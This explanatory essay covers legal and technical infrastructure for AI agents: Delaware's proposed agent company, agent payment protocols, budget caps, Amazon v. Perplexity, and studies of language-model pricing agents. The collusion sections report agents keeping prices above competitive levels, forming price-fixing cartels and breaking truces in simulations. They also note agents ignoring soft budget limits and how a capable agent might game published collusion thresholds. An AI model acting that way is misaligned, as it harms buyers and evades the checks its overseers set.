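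John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that companies will use autonomous agents whatever the law says, and that a legal identity gives responsibility and damages "a defined target". Without one, they expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have a stake in the plan. Nay runs the AI firm Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee that decides who may take part. She has also said that fees from a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", as Spotlight Delaware reported.

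Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. The member supplies the starting capital and is generally not liable for the company's debts. The member loses this protection if it uses the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allows business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. A violation also counts as "wilful" if the member did not know but should have known that the conduct was illegal.

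The draft deals with knowledge more directly than the Singapore court did. It presumes that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Under these presumptions, if an AIC sold ether at 250 times the market price, its lawyers could hardly argue that nobody there knew the buyer was mistaken. Taken literally, the rule would also cover facts that the agent may have had no reason to consider, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive far more facts than any human manager could be expected to know.

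The draft addresses the problem of authority by requiring a reasonably detailed public statement of the company's purpose. The company has power to act only within that purpose, and the draft treats outsiders as knowing what is in the public filings. A supplier would therefore need to check that the purpose covered garden furniture before selling to the agent. This makes the limits clearer than a private instruction does, but leaves the supplier with some of the work of checking that the agent stays within them. The draft does not specify what happens to a contract that exceeds the limits.

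Critics disagree about whether the member's protection is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, doubts that it would protect owners as intended, as Jenkins (2026) reports.

The text gives some support to both. A member must add money whenever necessary to keep the company "adequately capitalized", which means, among other things, that its assets exceed its debts plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. Creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, the company has $150,000, and its agent runs up a debt of $1 million. Read literally, the draft requires the member to add more than $900,000, which comes close to making the member pay the debt. A court would have to reconcile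 this with the clause that makes the debt the company's alone.

During the trial, however, only organisations can apply to be members, and a member may be a limited liability company. If that company ran out of money, its owners would not normally have to pay its debts. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised, but the strength of this safeguard would depend largely on how carefully the committee checked and how high the Secretary of State set the minimum. An AIC cannot own another AIC, which at least prevents long chains of them.

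The trial would last 30 months, and no single test could run longer than 24. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the liability protection applies, that the state does not endorse it, and when the test is due to end. The agent would have to record its every action. Officials could shut a company down, and consumer-protection and criminal law would still apply. But the committee could exempt participants from other Delaware rules. The public would also have no right to see the records that participants submit, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the trial had worked.

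The proposal is not law. In late October 2026 James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on such state schemes. On 19 November Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the state legislature. Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027.

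The draft would send every dispute over an AIC's test transactions to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which would be slow and expensive for a disagreement about a $10 translation. Businesses often choose private arbitration instead, and the American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, released a Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. But arbitration depends on consent. If agents A and B had agreed to it without telling anyone, B's principal could object that its agent had no authority to do so, and someone would have to settle that question before considering the translation.

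## What do identity, payment and access systems let an agent do?

A court can hold a principal to its agent's deal only if somebody can show whose agent it was. Suppose the shop in the running-shoe example receives an order with a working card number from software it has never dealt with. The shop cannot tell from the order alone whether it came from a customer or a thief, or whom to pursue if the payment fails.

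*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that influence what agents do and what effects they have. The paper gives it three functions. Attribution connects an act to a particular agent, and often to a person or company that can be held responsible. Interaction systems shape how agents deal with others, for example by holding money in escrow, giving agents a separate interface to a website, or pausing an agent until a human approves. Response systems detect harm through incident reports and repair it through rollbacks, which undo an agent's acts as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

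For attribution, Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each running copy of an agent, because two copies of one model can have different users, tools and memories. The ID could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates. An intermediary could keep the principal's name private from shops and release it only in a dispute, much as internet providers identify customers for criminal investigations.

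*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

### Why good training does not reassure a stranger

Developers mostly try to make agents safe by changing the agents themselves. Chan and colleagues compare this to training drivers, and they compare infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. The two approaches work together, but changes to the agent alone give a shop little assurance.

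The shop didn't see the agent's training and can't see its principal's instructions. An obedient agent may be acting for someone with a stolen card, and prompt injection may have hijacked an honest agent before it reached the shop. Even if the agent is honest, the shop needs someone to recover its losses from if the sale goes wrong.

The shop could learn more from certificates, such as which tools the agent can use or how often a human reviews its actions. But somebody has to check these claims, because sellers with the most to hide have the most reason to want a certificate that is easy to get. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

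### One purchase, step by step

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. The protocol centres on mandates, signed digital records of what a principal has authorised. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

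Suppose the principal wants size 42 running shoes for at most $120 and will be asleep when the sale starts. The principal first reads these conditions on a trusted screen, separate from the agent, and signs them. The signed conditions are an open mandate because they do not yet name a particular pair. The screen is separate because, under AP2's principles, a language model's ambiguous output is not enough to prove what anyone intended.

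The agent then finds a pair for $110. The shop signs its offer, and the buyer's side signs a closed mandate for that purchase. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which fits the protocol into a wider standard for online checkouts, requires the closed mandate to contain the shop's complete signed offer, so neither side can later claim a different price.

The AP2 specification makes the merchant responsible for verifying that the agent may buy these particular items. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment method, and the merchant's payment processor verifies that it is authorised for this checkout. The protocol doesn't move money, as Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* points out. A card network, bank or stablecoin system does that. (A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.) In a dispute, both sides can produce the mandates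 as evidence.

The $120 limit is regimentation only if someone in this chain refuses a $150 payment. A limit on total spending is harder to apply. An agent that showed the same open mandate to two shops might buy a $110 pair from each, with both purchases within the limit. Neither shop can see the other's sale, so the wallet or card issuer has to track the total. A card with a $120 limit would block the second purchase whatever the mandate allowed.

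### Two other ways to pay

The protocol x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, takes its name from the web's rarely used error code 402, "Payment Required". An agent asks a server for data, such as a freight price. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address for payment. The agent signs a stablecoin transfer for that amount and repeats its request, and the server confirms the payment before sending the data. The operator of the freight-price database could use x402 to charge a cent per query, so that flooding the database would cost money but an urgent job could still go through.

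Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop decide whether to let an agent use its website. The agent signs its requests to the site, and the shop checks the signature against keys that Visa has on record. Payment then goes through the card network.

| | AP2 | x402 | Visa's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a signature | The principal's conditions and the purchase | A transfer of a stated amount | The agent's request to the shop |
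| What the seller can verify | The principal authorised this purchase | The payment is good | Visa recognises this agent |
| How the money moves | Card, bank or stablecoin | Usually stablecoin | Card |
| How a buyer gets money back | Under the payment method's rules | If the seller agrees | Under the card network's rules |

These systems can be combined. A shop could admit an agent because Visa recognises it, then ask for a mandate before selling it anything.

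### Who pays for the wrong shoes?

The checks before payment are regimentation, because a purchase without a valid signature does not go through. Disputes and refunds are enforcement, since they come after the purchase and move the loss to whoever should bear it. Some mistakes pass every check, such as buying bright orange shoes in the right size for $110. The principal then has to keep the shoes or rely on the shop's returns policy.

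If the principal was awake and approved that exact pair on the trusted screen, the signed mandate makes it even harder to blame anyone else. If the agent bought hiking boots instead, the principal can show that the purchase broke the conditions, and the shop or processor that let it through has the weaker case. A shop that takes the money and sends nothing would owe a refund under any of these arrangements, though with x402 the buyer may have no card company to help recover the money.

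AP2 is meant to supply evidence for such decisions, which payment networks and courts still have to make. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an early version of the specification included an illustrative table of who would be liable in cases such as stolen accounts and wrong picks. The table was meant to place losses on a user, merchant or card issuer, and on the agent only if one of its own important decisions was wrong. But an agent cannot owe money, so somebody would still have to decide whether its developer or its principal pays. Chan and colleagues make the general point that tying an agent to a person does not settle how much of the loss that person should bear.

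A principal can limit the damage by choosing a payment method that suits the purchase. An agent that buys data for a cent at a time can use x402 with $5 in its wallet, because $5 is then the most it can lose. For a $2,000 laptop, the right to dispute a card payment is worth more than fast settlement.

Chan and colleagues warn that if rollbacks such as refunds are easy to get, users may supervise their agents less and developers may take less care, because someone else pays for the mistakes. They suggest offering rollbacks as insurance, with premiums and deductibles.

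### If someone could forge a signature

All three systems assume that only the holder of a secret key can sign with it. According to Eco, AP2 uses a signature method called ECDSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can work out a secret key from its public key. Anyone who could do that could sign mandates in other people's names. The shop's checks would pass, and the record would point to the wrong person.

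A large enough quantum computer could use a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994 to recover the secret key behind an ECDSA signature. In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, issued three standards for cryptography designed to resist such computers, two of them for signatures. ECDSA is not among them, so a payment protocol that relies on it would have to switch to another signature scheme.

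Signature methods should be easy to replace, but this is difficult to achieve once thousands of shops and wallets depend on one. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and lets any network claim to have a route to another. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. A version with verifiable routes exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

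### Caps on time and computing

An agent can also lose its principal's money without making a purchase, because its model calls cost money. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that deployed four research agents in late 2025. Two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000.

An Agent Contract is more like a budget than a contract between two parties. It sets the agent's inputs, expected output, permitted tools, and limits on resources and time, and it defines what counts as success and what ends the job. The resources can include money, searches, calls to outside services and tokens (the small pieces of text developers use to measure a model's work). An agent can divide its budget among sub-agents, but their shares cannot add up to more than the whole. With $5, it could give two sub-agents $2 and $3, but not $3 each.

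Ye and Tan distinguish "soft" enforcement, in which the agent is told how much of its budget is left, from "hard" enforcement, in which separate software stops the agent. Soft enforcement is only advice, and models often ignore it when a budget is tight. Hard enforcement is a form of regimentation, and it suits agents created for a single task because they no longer exist to be penalized afterwards. But the software can count the tokens used by a model call only when the call ends. In one test, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Ye and Tan report no violations of the budget rule in 50 trials because the rule covers how many tokens agents receive, not how many they use. They recommend keeping 10% to 15% of the total in reserve. With a total of 100,000 tokens, even a 15% reserve would have been 1,000 tokens too small to cover the overrun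 in this test.

In their largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 problems, and another tested it and asked for revisions. The table compares pairs of agents with and without a contract.

| Average per problem | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Rounds of revision | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The 50,000-token cap can hardly have caused the 90% saving, because the agents with contracts rarely came near it. They also had a limit of three rounds instead of six, and reminders of how much budget remained. Calls fell by half and the average call became about 80% shorter, so the reminders probably account for much of the saving. Of the 70 problems, the agents with contracts solved 37 and the others solved 42. Ye and Tan report that this difference was not statistically significant, but with so few problems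 a real loss of quality could easily go undetected.

An agent that trades also needs a safe point at which to stop when it reaches a cap. If it runs out of time after ordering goods but before paying for them, it leaves its principal in debt and possibly in breach of contract.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent with a valid mandate and plenty of money still can't buy from a shop that refuses to serve it. The main American lawsuit on this point concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional assistant can shop for its user, including in the user's Amazon account.

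Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. Perplexity also declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued a few days later, in November, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US federal law against hacking) and a similar Californian law.

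Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that 2016 decision, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can shut out a third party even if users willingly gave that party their passwords. No court had applied this to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued.

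The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet's assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool and not a person. The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon, and Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary users of AI browsers into criminals.

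The court said an injunction against the assistant "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court decided only whether Amazon could get an order before trial, and an agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's own servers might fare worse. The court also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be effective. As Ropes & Gray note, the data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under the same hacking law, but then lost over LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

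Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The ruling relied on what those servers did and did not do, so a dispute about them could reopen the question. The case is back in the district court, with no final judgment.

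### Who decides which agents may enter?

The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

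Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide whether to deal with an intermediary, as restaurants do with delivery apps. The comparison is fair in one respect, since Amazon has to handle the complaints when an agent orders the wrong thing. It works less well for an agent that runs in the customer's own browser. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Perplexity's position that the only relevant access "was by users of the Comet browser", and those users already have the right to shop on Amazon. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, agrees that the user operates the tool.

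Amazon also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells advertising on its pages and has its own shopping assistants. Perplexity accuses it of bombarding shoppers with ads, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product will ignore most of them. Amazon objects that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, but this may hurt customers or only Amazon. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. A blanket ban could reflect security concerns, but it would also keep customers away from rival assistants.

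The law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer. Commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he accepts that websites need a right to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim a broader right than they need. If every site's terms could ban agents, people might constantly break contracts without knowing it.

The dispute also complicates the case for agent IDs. A shop can use signed identities to trust agents it hasn't dealt with before, but also to block every agent made by a competitor. Because Perplexity refused to label its assistant, the assistant was harder to hold accountable and to exclude. Developers will be reluctant to adopt IDs if doing so gets their agents blocked.

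Whoever keeps the list of recognised agents can also leave a rival off it. Chan and colleagues worry that a dominant company could make its IDs or reputation scores useless elsewhere, much as a restaurant cannot take its Yelp reviews to Google. Handing a protocol to an industry body, as Google did with AP2, reduces one company's control, but large firms may still dominate the body.

A regulator could require agents to identify themselves and, in return, require large marketplaces to admit any agent that meets published security standards. Amazon could then exclude an agent for storing passwords carelessly, but not just for skipping advertisements. The standards would be hard to write, because the marketplace knows the most about its own security and has the strongest reason to make them too strict.

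## Do rules against collusion hold without penalties?

Agents from competing sellers in the same marketplace can watch one another's prices and respond within seconds. These fast responses can drive prices down or keep them high. Collusion is coordination among competitors that raises their profits at buyers' expense, and sellers can do it without an agreement.

Suppose two agents sell identical translations that cost $6 each to produce, and 100 buyers a day will pay up to $10. If both agents charge $10, each sells 50 translations and earns $200 a day. If one cuts its price to $9.90, it wins every buyer and earns $390 that day. But the other agent sees the cut and can respond the next morning. If the two then undercut each other down to cost, neither earns anything. In that case, the first cut gains $190 once and loses $200 on every later day, so an agent that expects at least one more day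 of trading earns more by staying at $10.

The reasoning is the same as in the repeated flooding game, where A and B both gained by moderating. Cooperation harmed nobody in that game, but here it makes buyers pay $10 for something that costs $6. Whatever helps agents cooperate, such as dealing with each other repeatedly or seeing each other's past conduct, can also help them collude.

### High prices without an agreement

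In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple programs, given enough time, can learn by themselves to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the profit from each price and updates the estimate by trial and error. They also learned to punish a price cut with several periods of lower prices, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Some high prices may instead be a learning failure. Hadfield and Koh discuss research suggesting that such programs get stuck at high prices because they try too few alternatives, and that forcing them to explore lowers prices.

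These programs also learn slowly. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs in markets for identical goods. Most pairs ended up charging close to cost, but programs that learned only from their own profits took 100,000 to ten million periods to get there. At one price change an hour, 100,000 periods is more than 11 years.

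Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents sell similar but not identical products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. In scaled units, each product cost $1 to make, the competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged $1.92. The agents' prices consistently settled above the competitive level.

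A few words in the prompt changed how far prices were above that level. When the prompt included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability, the agents' joint profits came close to a monopolist's. When it instead included a statement that lower prices usually lead to more sales, the average price was lower, at $1.69.

Fish and colleagues tested whether worry about price wars kept prices up. They went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent set a substantially higher price than before. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price slightly. Worry about price wars can be only part of the explanation, since the agents mentioned them in just 239 of about 88,000 planning sentences.

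Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, after two years of progress in language models, and prices were still above the competitive level. The average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and profits were about 43% of the way.

How a seller sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues had some agents read the raw history of both sellers' prices and name a new price every period. Two such agents could keep prices high even when their goods were identical. Other agents read a summary of past results and set the odds of charging various prices over the next 25 periods. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who examined only the model and its prompt could miss what was keeping prices up.

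Agents that can send messages sometimes collude openly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a business simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes another Andon Labs test, in which Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors, so its schemes were not very stable.

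Most of the research concerns markets with only two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers. Differences between sellers can also make collusion harder. The model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that an impatient agent will undermine high prices because it gives less weight to future retaliation. But some real markets have only two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that in German local markets with two petrol stations, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

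### A market with two firms and two goods

Competitors can also collude by dividing a market so that each stays out of the others' parts. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) looked for this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Two firms could each make goods A and B. The price of each good was $100 minus $0.50 for each unit of it on sale. In the main version, one firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. At the Nash equilibrium, which is the benchmark for competition, each firm makes 46.7 units of its cheaper good and 26.7 of the other, and both goods sell for $63.33. If the firms collude fully, each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other. The price of both goods rises to $70, and each firm's profit rises from $1,444 to $1,800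 a round.

The firms do not need to discuss the arrangement. A firm that broke it by making some of its rival's good could earn an extra $200 in the first round, but would risk losing the $356 a round that collusion brings.

In one run, two copies of GPT-4.1 divided the market completely. Consumers got 73% of the benefit they would have had at the Nash equilibrium, close to the 67% that full collusion would have left them. Many of the six models Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few also restricted output at consumers' expense. The prompt may have encouraged division with its advice that making little or none of a product could be justified when costs were high.

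In January 2026 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions in the same market. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, and a warning that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, the firms faced penalties.

The penalties followed a governance graph, a published document that listed the standings a firm could have and the events that moved it from one to another. Each round, a program checked the firms' output against fixed thresholds, such as a limit on how far one firm could dominate a good. A firm that crossed them received a warning, and if the problem persisted, it paid a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension, typically for five rounds, during which the firm could not produce anything. Firms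 with clean records for two rounds could earn credits towards lower fines. A second program imposed the penalties and could take only the steps listed in the document.

Warnings and fines are enforcement, while suspension is regimentation, which the designers made hard to reach.

Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself, and the other three pairings matched two different models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tier depended on how much one firm dominated the market for each good and how unevenly each firm split its output between the goods, both compared with the Nash equilibrium.

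| | No rule | Written prohibition | Published penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Two firms' total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference on average. It may have affected models differently, since the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. With 15 runs each, chance could explain some of that difference. The penalties lowered the average tier in all six pairings.

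Instructions without penalties sometimes work. Sajja and Zimmermann's catering agents broke far fewer contracts after a sentence told them not to. That rule was easier to follow than a ban on collusion, because an agent can tell when it is withholding a payment. A firm that makes less of an unprofitable good may not recognise this as market division. The firms banned from colluding were also instructed to maximise their own profit.

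Besides the threat of fines, each firm in the third condition received a notice every round that gave its standing and advised it to "diversify across commodities". Firms under the written prohibition received the same general text each time and no feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeated, specific advice, and no condition tested the notices without the fines. The lack of this test also weakens the wider claim that institutions can achieve some of what alignment is meant to achieve.

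### How large must a penalty be?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base their penalties on a simple condition. Let Δπ be the extra profit a firm makes each round by colluding, p the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S the firm's expected loss if it does. Colluding then changes the firm's expected profit by Δπ − pS, so it does not pay when

pS ≥ Δπ.

For example, if collusion brings a firm $100 a round and the chance of a penalty is 0.25, the penalty must average at least $400 to offset the gain. Halving the chance of a penalty doubles the amount needed.

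In the two-good market, full collusion brings each firm an extra $356 a round on a profit of $1,800. The table shows how likely each fine must be to cancel that gain.

| Fine as a share of the round's profit | Amount | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $630 | 56% |
| 75% | $1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | $1,800 | 20% |

If the chance of being caught were 25%, only the largest fine would be enough to deter collusion. The program checks complete figures every round, so it should catch obvious market division much more often than that. But the first sanction took effect at about round 5 on average and was normally a warning, which costs nothing. The condition counts only one round's gain, although the penalty may come several rounds later. A firm that colludes fully for four rounds before its first fine has already gained $1,422, so even a certain fine of 35% or 75% would come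 too late to make collusion unprofitable. Repeated fines and the threat of suspension partly make up for this delay.

The threat of penalties alone did not deter the agents in most runs. The programs imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Many agents seem to have changed course only after a sanction, and some did not change even then. One firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028 in fines by round 25 and still had no clean rounds.

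### What happened to prices?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report prices or consumers' gains, and the collusion tiers are a poor substitute for them. But the costs and the price formula are known, so we can calculate how various outcomes would affect buyers. In the table, consumers' gain is the most buyers would have been willing to pay for both goods in one round, minus what they paid.

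| Each firm's output (cheaper good, other good) | Price | Each firm's profit | Consumers' gain | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (46.7, 26.7) | $63.33 | $1,444 | $2,689 | 0 |
| Full collusion (60, 0) | $70.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Specialisation with high output (80, 5) | $57.50 | $1,438 | $3,613 | 4 |
| Equilibrium mix with less output (38.2, 21.8) | $70.00 | $1,582 | $1,800 | 0 |

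The third row is realistic, since agents in the experiments by Lin and colleagues often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other, according to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. The tiers class this outcome as severe collusion, even though the firms earn slightly less than at the Nash equilibrium and consumers are much better off. Each firm is mostly making the good it can produce for $10 less, which an efficient market would encourage. The tiers allow for the specialisation that cost differences produce at equilibrium, but count any further specialisation as a sign of collusion.

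The fourth row shows how firms could game the thresholds. If both firms cut their output of both goods by the same proportion, their market shares do not change and the run gets a tier of 0, but buyers still pay the full collusive price. The program also looks for sudden simultaneous changes and for output that stays unusually similar between firms, but a gradual cut might not trigger either test. The agents in the experiment had little opportunity to develop such a strategy. A more capable agent that could read the published thresholds might find it quickly.

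Profits give a rough idea of how much the firms gained by specialising. At the Nash equilibrium, the two firms together earn $2,889 a round, or $72,222 over 25 rounds. Under full collusion, they would earn $90,000 over the same period. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds, because one of the published notices comes from round 25. Without a rule, the firms earned $79,829 on average, which is at most 43% of the way from the Nash equilibrium to full collusion. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less than they would have at the Nash equilibrium.

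The experiment is good evidence that penalties, together with the notices, made firms specialise less, but weak evidence that they made goods cheaper. Total profits fell under the penalties, but the fines account for some of that fall. A better test would use prices and consumers' gains as the main measures and include more than two firms.

### Why antitrust law looks for an agreement

A real competition authority usually cannot fine firms just because their market shares look suspicious. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a case under it needs some kind of agreement. Competitors that agree to fix prices break the law even if the plan fails. But it is generally legal for competitors to watch each other and separately decide to keep prices high, which economists call tacit collusion.

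The law makes this distinction for practical reasons. Two petrol stations on the same road cannot help seeing each other's signs, and a judge could hardly order them to ignore them. If a court ordered them to charge the competitive price, it would have to work out what that price is. This was easy in the two-good market because the designers had chosen the costs and the price formula. Courts instead look for evidence that competitors had an understanding, such as messages between them or conduct that would otherwise make no sense. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge some unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but courts have been reluctant to extend this power to prices that merely move together.

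Pricing agents can raise prices as collusion does without leaving evidence of an agreement. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who doesn't want to collude and asks a language model whether it might. When they asked ChatGPT in October 2024, it replied that it would not. Several merchants could receive this assurance, use the same model in good faith and end up charging high prices. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a criminal antitrust official at the US Justice Department, as saying in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". However, a merchant can fail to understand its own software without having agreed anything with a competitor.

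The cartels in Andon Labs' simulations would be easier to prosecute. The agents exchanged proposals, which would leave a record. Since the law treats an agent as its principal's tool, a court might regard a price-fixing agreement between two agents as one between their principals. Criminal charges would be harder to prove because prosecutors normally have to show what a person intended.

### RealPage and the new state laws

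The main American dispute about pricing software concerns RealPage, whose programs recommend rents to landlords. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company and several large landlords. The states allege that landlords gave RealPage non-public data about their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies, and that RealPage used it to recommend rents to their competitors (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). RealPage also allegedly used several methods to get landlords to accept its recommendations automatically.

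The plaintiffs can present the landlords' conduct as an agreement because the landlords chose a common supplier and gave it information that competitors normally keep secret. Two agents that only watch public prices do neither.

The Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. It bars the company's software from using competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents, and requires any non-public data used to train its models to be at least 12 months old. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage argued the settlement also disposed of the states' claims, which the states denied. Around the start of October 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case. One of the landlords, LivCor, has agreed to pay $7 million and stop using other landlords' non-public data to set rents.

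A federal court has approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million in a separate case brought by renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). These settlements change what RealPage and its customers may do, but they do not establish how far antitrust law applies when software sets prices.

California and New York have passed their own laws on pricing algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method, used by two or more people, that uses competitors' data to set or influence prices. Using or supplying one is illegal as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or supplier coerces someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case under the state's main antitrust statute, because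 complaints no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It targets software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents with such software can break the law without speaking to another landlord. For residential rents, the law is therefore broader than California's.

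Neither law clearly covers what Fish and colleagues found. Two shops that use GPT-5.2 and give it each other's public prices might meet California's definition of using a common pricing algorithm. But a violation would still require a conspiracy or coercion, and the shops might know nothing about each other's software. New York's law would not apply to them because it covers only home rentals.

Some critics think such laws already go too far. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, argue that vague rules that vary from state to state leave companies unsure how they can use pricing software legally. Their concern is reasonable because software that responds to competitors' prices can also spread discounts faster.

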